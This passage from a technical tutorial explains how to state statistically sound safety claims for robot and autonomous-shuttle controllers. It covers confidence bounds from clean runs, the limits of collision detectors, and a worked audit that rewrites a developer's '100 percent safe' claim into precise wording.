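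Akella and Ames include most of what a reader needs in their claim about the simulator: the distribution of starts and goals, the length of a run, an upper bound of 0.14 percent on the violation probability, and the confidence level, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of error. But their calculation treats 10,000 time steps as independent trials, although the steps came from only 100 runs. Counting each run as one trial gives a bound of 12.9 percent at the same confidence. A further 50,000 simulated runs, in which the estimated violation rate was about zero, support the simulator claim better.

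They had no such additional runs for a four-legged robot that had to avoid four stationary obstacles. They report a bound of 0.19 percent by counting time steps in 50 clean runs on the physical robot, a total of 12.5 minutes of data. Counting runs instead gives a bound of 24 percent at the same confidence, or 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Wang and colleagues warn that a verified filter can fail when its assumptions about the state or the timing are wrong. They argue that formal guarantees about a model, guarantees that allow for bounded disturbances, and results from hardware tests should not all be called "safe" without qualification. The Robotarium result is a good reason to follow their advice, since a reader who saw only the word "safe" could not tell whether it referred to the filter's theory, the simulator or the robots.

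### Wording for each kind of evidence

The developer of the shuttle could use the following sentences. "Declared trips" stands for a full description of the scenario distribution.

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| One simulated trip | "No violation occurred in one simulated trip." |
| 1,000 repeats with the same seed and starting state | "The simulator reproduced the same trip 1,000 times. That trip contained no violation." |
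| A search that found nothing | "A search of 10,000 runs found no violation. The same search found a fault that we had planted." |
| 300 clean independent runs | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 percent of declared trips contain a violation in the simulator." |
| 3 violations in 300 independent runs | "Three of 300 trips contained a violation. With 95% confidence, the violation probability in the simulator is below 2.6 percent." |
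| Ten trainings, none of them unsafe | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 26 percent of trainings produce a controller that fails our 1,000-run test." |
| A complete check of the door program | "In this version of the door program, no sequence of the listed inputs can make the shuttle move with its door open or closing." |
| A proof | "If the listed conditions hold, the controller never violates the constraint." |

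The last two sentences are universal claims, but each is limited to what the developer checked or assumed. Without the "if", the last one would guarantee the behavior of the real machine, even though the result only covers a model of it.

Naming the constraint needs as much care as reporting the number of violations. A developer who writes "no collision observed" has evidence only that the detector recorded no collision in those runs. As Wang and colleagues point out, a cost that counts only collisions may leave out excessive force, spills, dropped objects and passing too close to people.

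The detector may also miss some collisions. In the navigation test by Pham and colleagues, only a forward step can trigger the simulator's collision flag, so the flag would miss an agent that swung into a lamp while turning. If the flag is never triggered during a run, "no shortened forward steps" is therefore a more accurate claim than "no collisions".

A collision rate should be reported alongside any success rate. In Hao's simulation, the robot arm could pass through pillars, so the plain success rate stayed near 100 percent even when a controller collided in 80 percent of its runs. Hao reports the safe success rate and the collision rate together, and gives the number of training seeds in each table's caption so that readers can see whether a figure comes from three trainings or thirty.

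The developer should also name the method behind an upper bound. Pham and colleagues use the Wilson interval, an approximate method that, unlike the bootstrap, still gives a useful range when there are no violations. For n clean runs, its one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is:

z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.645

For 300 clean runs, this bound is 0.89 percent, slightly below the exact bound of 0.99 percent. A controller with a violation probability just above 0.89 percent would produce 300 clean runs 6.8 percent of the time, so the error rate can exceed the stated 5 percent. A developer who needs to show a probability below 0.9 percent could pass with this bound but fail with the exact one.

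If the system has a safety layer or an emergency brake, the report also has to describe what happens when that component takes over. Wang and colleagues recommend stating how often the system replans, how much delay it tolerates and what it does when no plan satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, a good safety record may come from frequent emergency stops without the reader knowing.

### Auditing the shuttle developer's sentence

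The developer originally reported "zero violations, 100 percent safe, 30 percent safety margin" after one simulated trip. The table lists what a reader needs to judge that claim and gives hypothetical results from a better test.

| Item | Original report | New test |
|---|---|---|
| System version | not stated | release 5, with its emergency brake on |
| Constraint and limit | not stated | at least 2.0 m from any pedestrian, as the operating permit requires |
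| Detector | not stated | exact simulator positions, checked every 0.02 s |
| Scenario distribution | not stated | weekday trips in daylight and dry weather, with up to six pedestrians, some stepping out from behind parked vans |
| End of a run | not stated | on arrival or, after 15 minutes, once the shuttle has braked to a stop |
| Independent runs | 1, not stated | 300, all drawn for this test |
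| Seeds | not stated | one training seed, and a new evaluation seed for each run |
| Runs with a violation | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | not stated, 95% at best | 1.0% |
| Lowest margin | "30 percent" | 0.31 m at the recorded steps |
| Trips completed | not stated | 282 of 300 |
| Baseline | none | release 4 in the same scenarios, with 7 violations and 285 trips completed |
| Simulator error | not stated | real margin up to 0.20 m lower in 59 paired trials on a test track |

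The upper bound, 0.99 percent before rounding, applies only to this one trained controller.

The distance to a pedestrian can dip by up to 7.0 × 0.02/2 = 0.07 m between checks 0.02 s apart, so the margin was at least 0.31 − 0.07 = 0.24 m in every run, or 12 percent of the required distance. Wilks' rule needs 299 runs for a 99 percent tolerance limit with 95 percent confidence, and the developer has 300. The developer can therefore claim, with that confidence, that at least 99 percent of such trips in the simulator have a margin of 0.24 m or more. This claim implies that fewer than 1 percent contain a violation, so the developer can state both results without allowing for extra error.

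None of release 5's 282 completed trips contained a violation, so its safe success rate was 94.0 percent. Release 4 completed 285 trips, but 6 contained a violation, so its safe success rate was 93.0 percent (279 trips). In seven scenarios, one release violated the constraint and the other did not, and the violation was release 4's every time. The exact McNemar test gives p = 2/2⁷, or about 0.016, which is good evidence that release 5 violates the constraint less often in these scenarios.

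The track trials used a moving dummy pedestrian. In the worst pair, the real margin was 0.20 m lower than the simulated one. Subtracting this from the simulated result of 0.24 m leaves only 0.04 m. The shuttle had no violations in the 59 track trials. If the developer drew those trials independently from a declared set of track conditions, this puts an upper bound of 5.0 percent on the violation probability on the track.

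The developer can now write:

> Release 5 of the shuttle controller, with its emergency brake on, stayed at least 2.0 m from every pedestrian in 300 independently drawn simulated trips. The trips represent weekday service in daylight and dry weather, with up to six pedestrians. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1 percent of such trips would violate the 2.0 m limit in the simulator, and at least 99 percent would stay 0.24 m or more beyond it. Release 5 completed 282 of the 300 trips. In the same scenarios, release 4 completed 285 and violated the limit in 7. In 59 trials on a test track, the real margin beyond the limit was up to 0.20 m smaller than in the simulator, and no violation occurred. We have not tested the shuttle in rain or darkness.

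A one-sentence version of the claim could be "There were no violations in 300 simulated trips, so the violation rate in the simulator is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence." This result does not support the phrase "100 percent safe", because the upper bound on the violation rate is not zero.

If the emergency brake follows the rule based on g₂, the developer can still make one universal claim: "If the shuttle detects a stationary pedestrian while g₂ is at least zero, and can brake at 3 m/s² without delay, it will stop at least 2.0 m away." An engineer can check this claim with the algebra above and then measure the brakes, the delay and the sensor separately.
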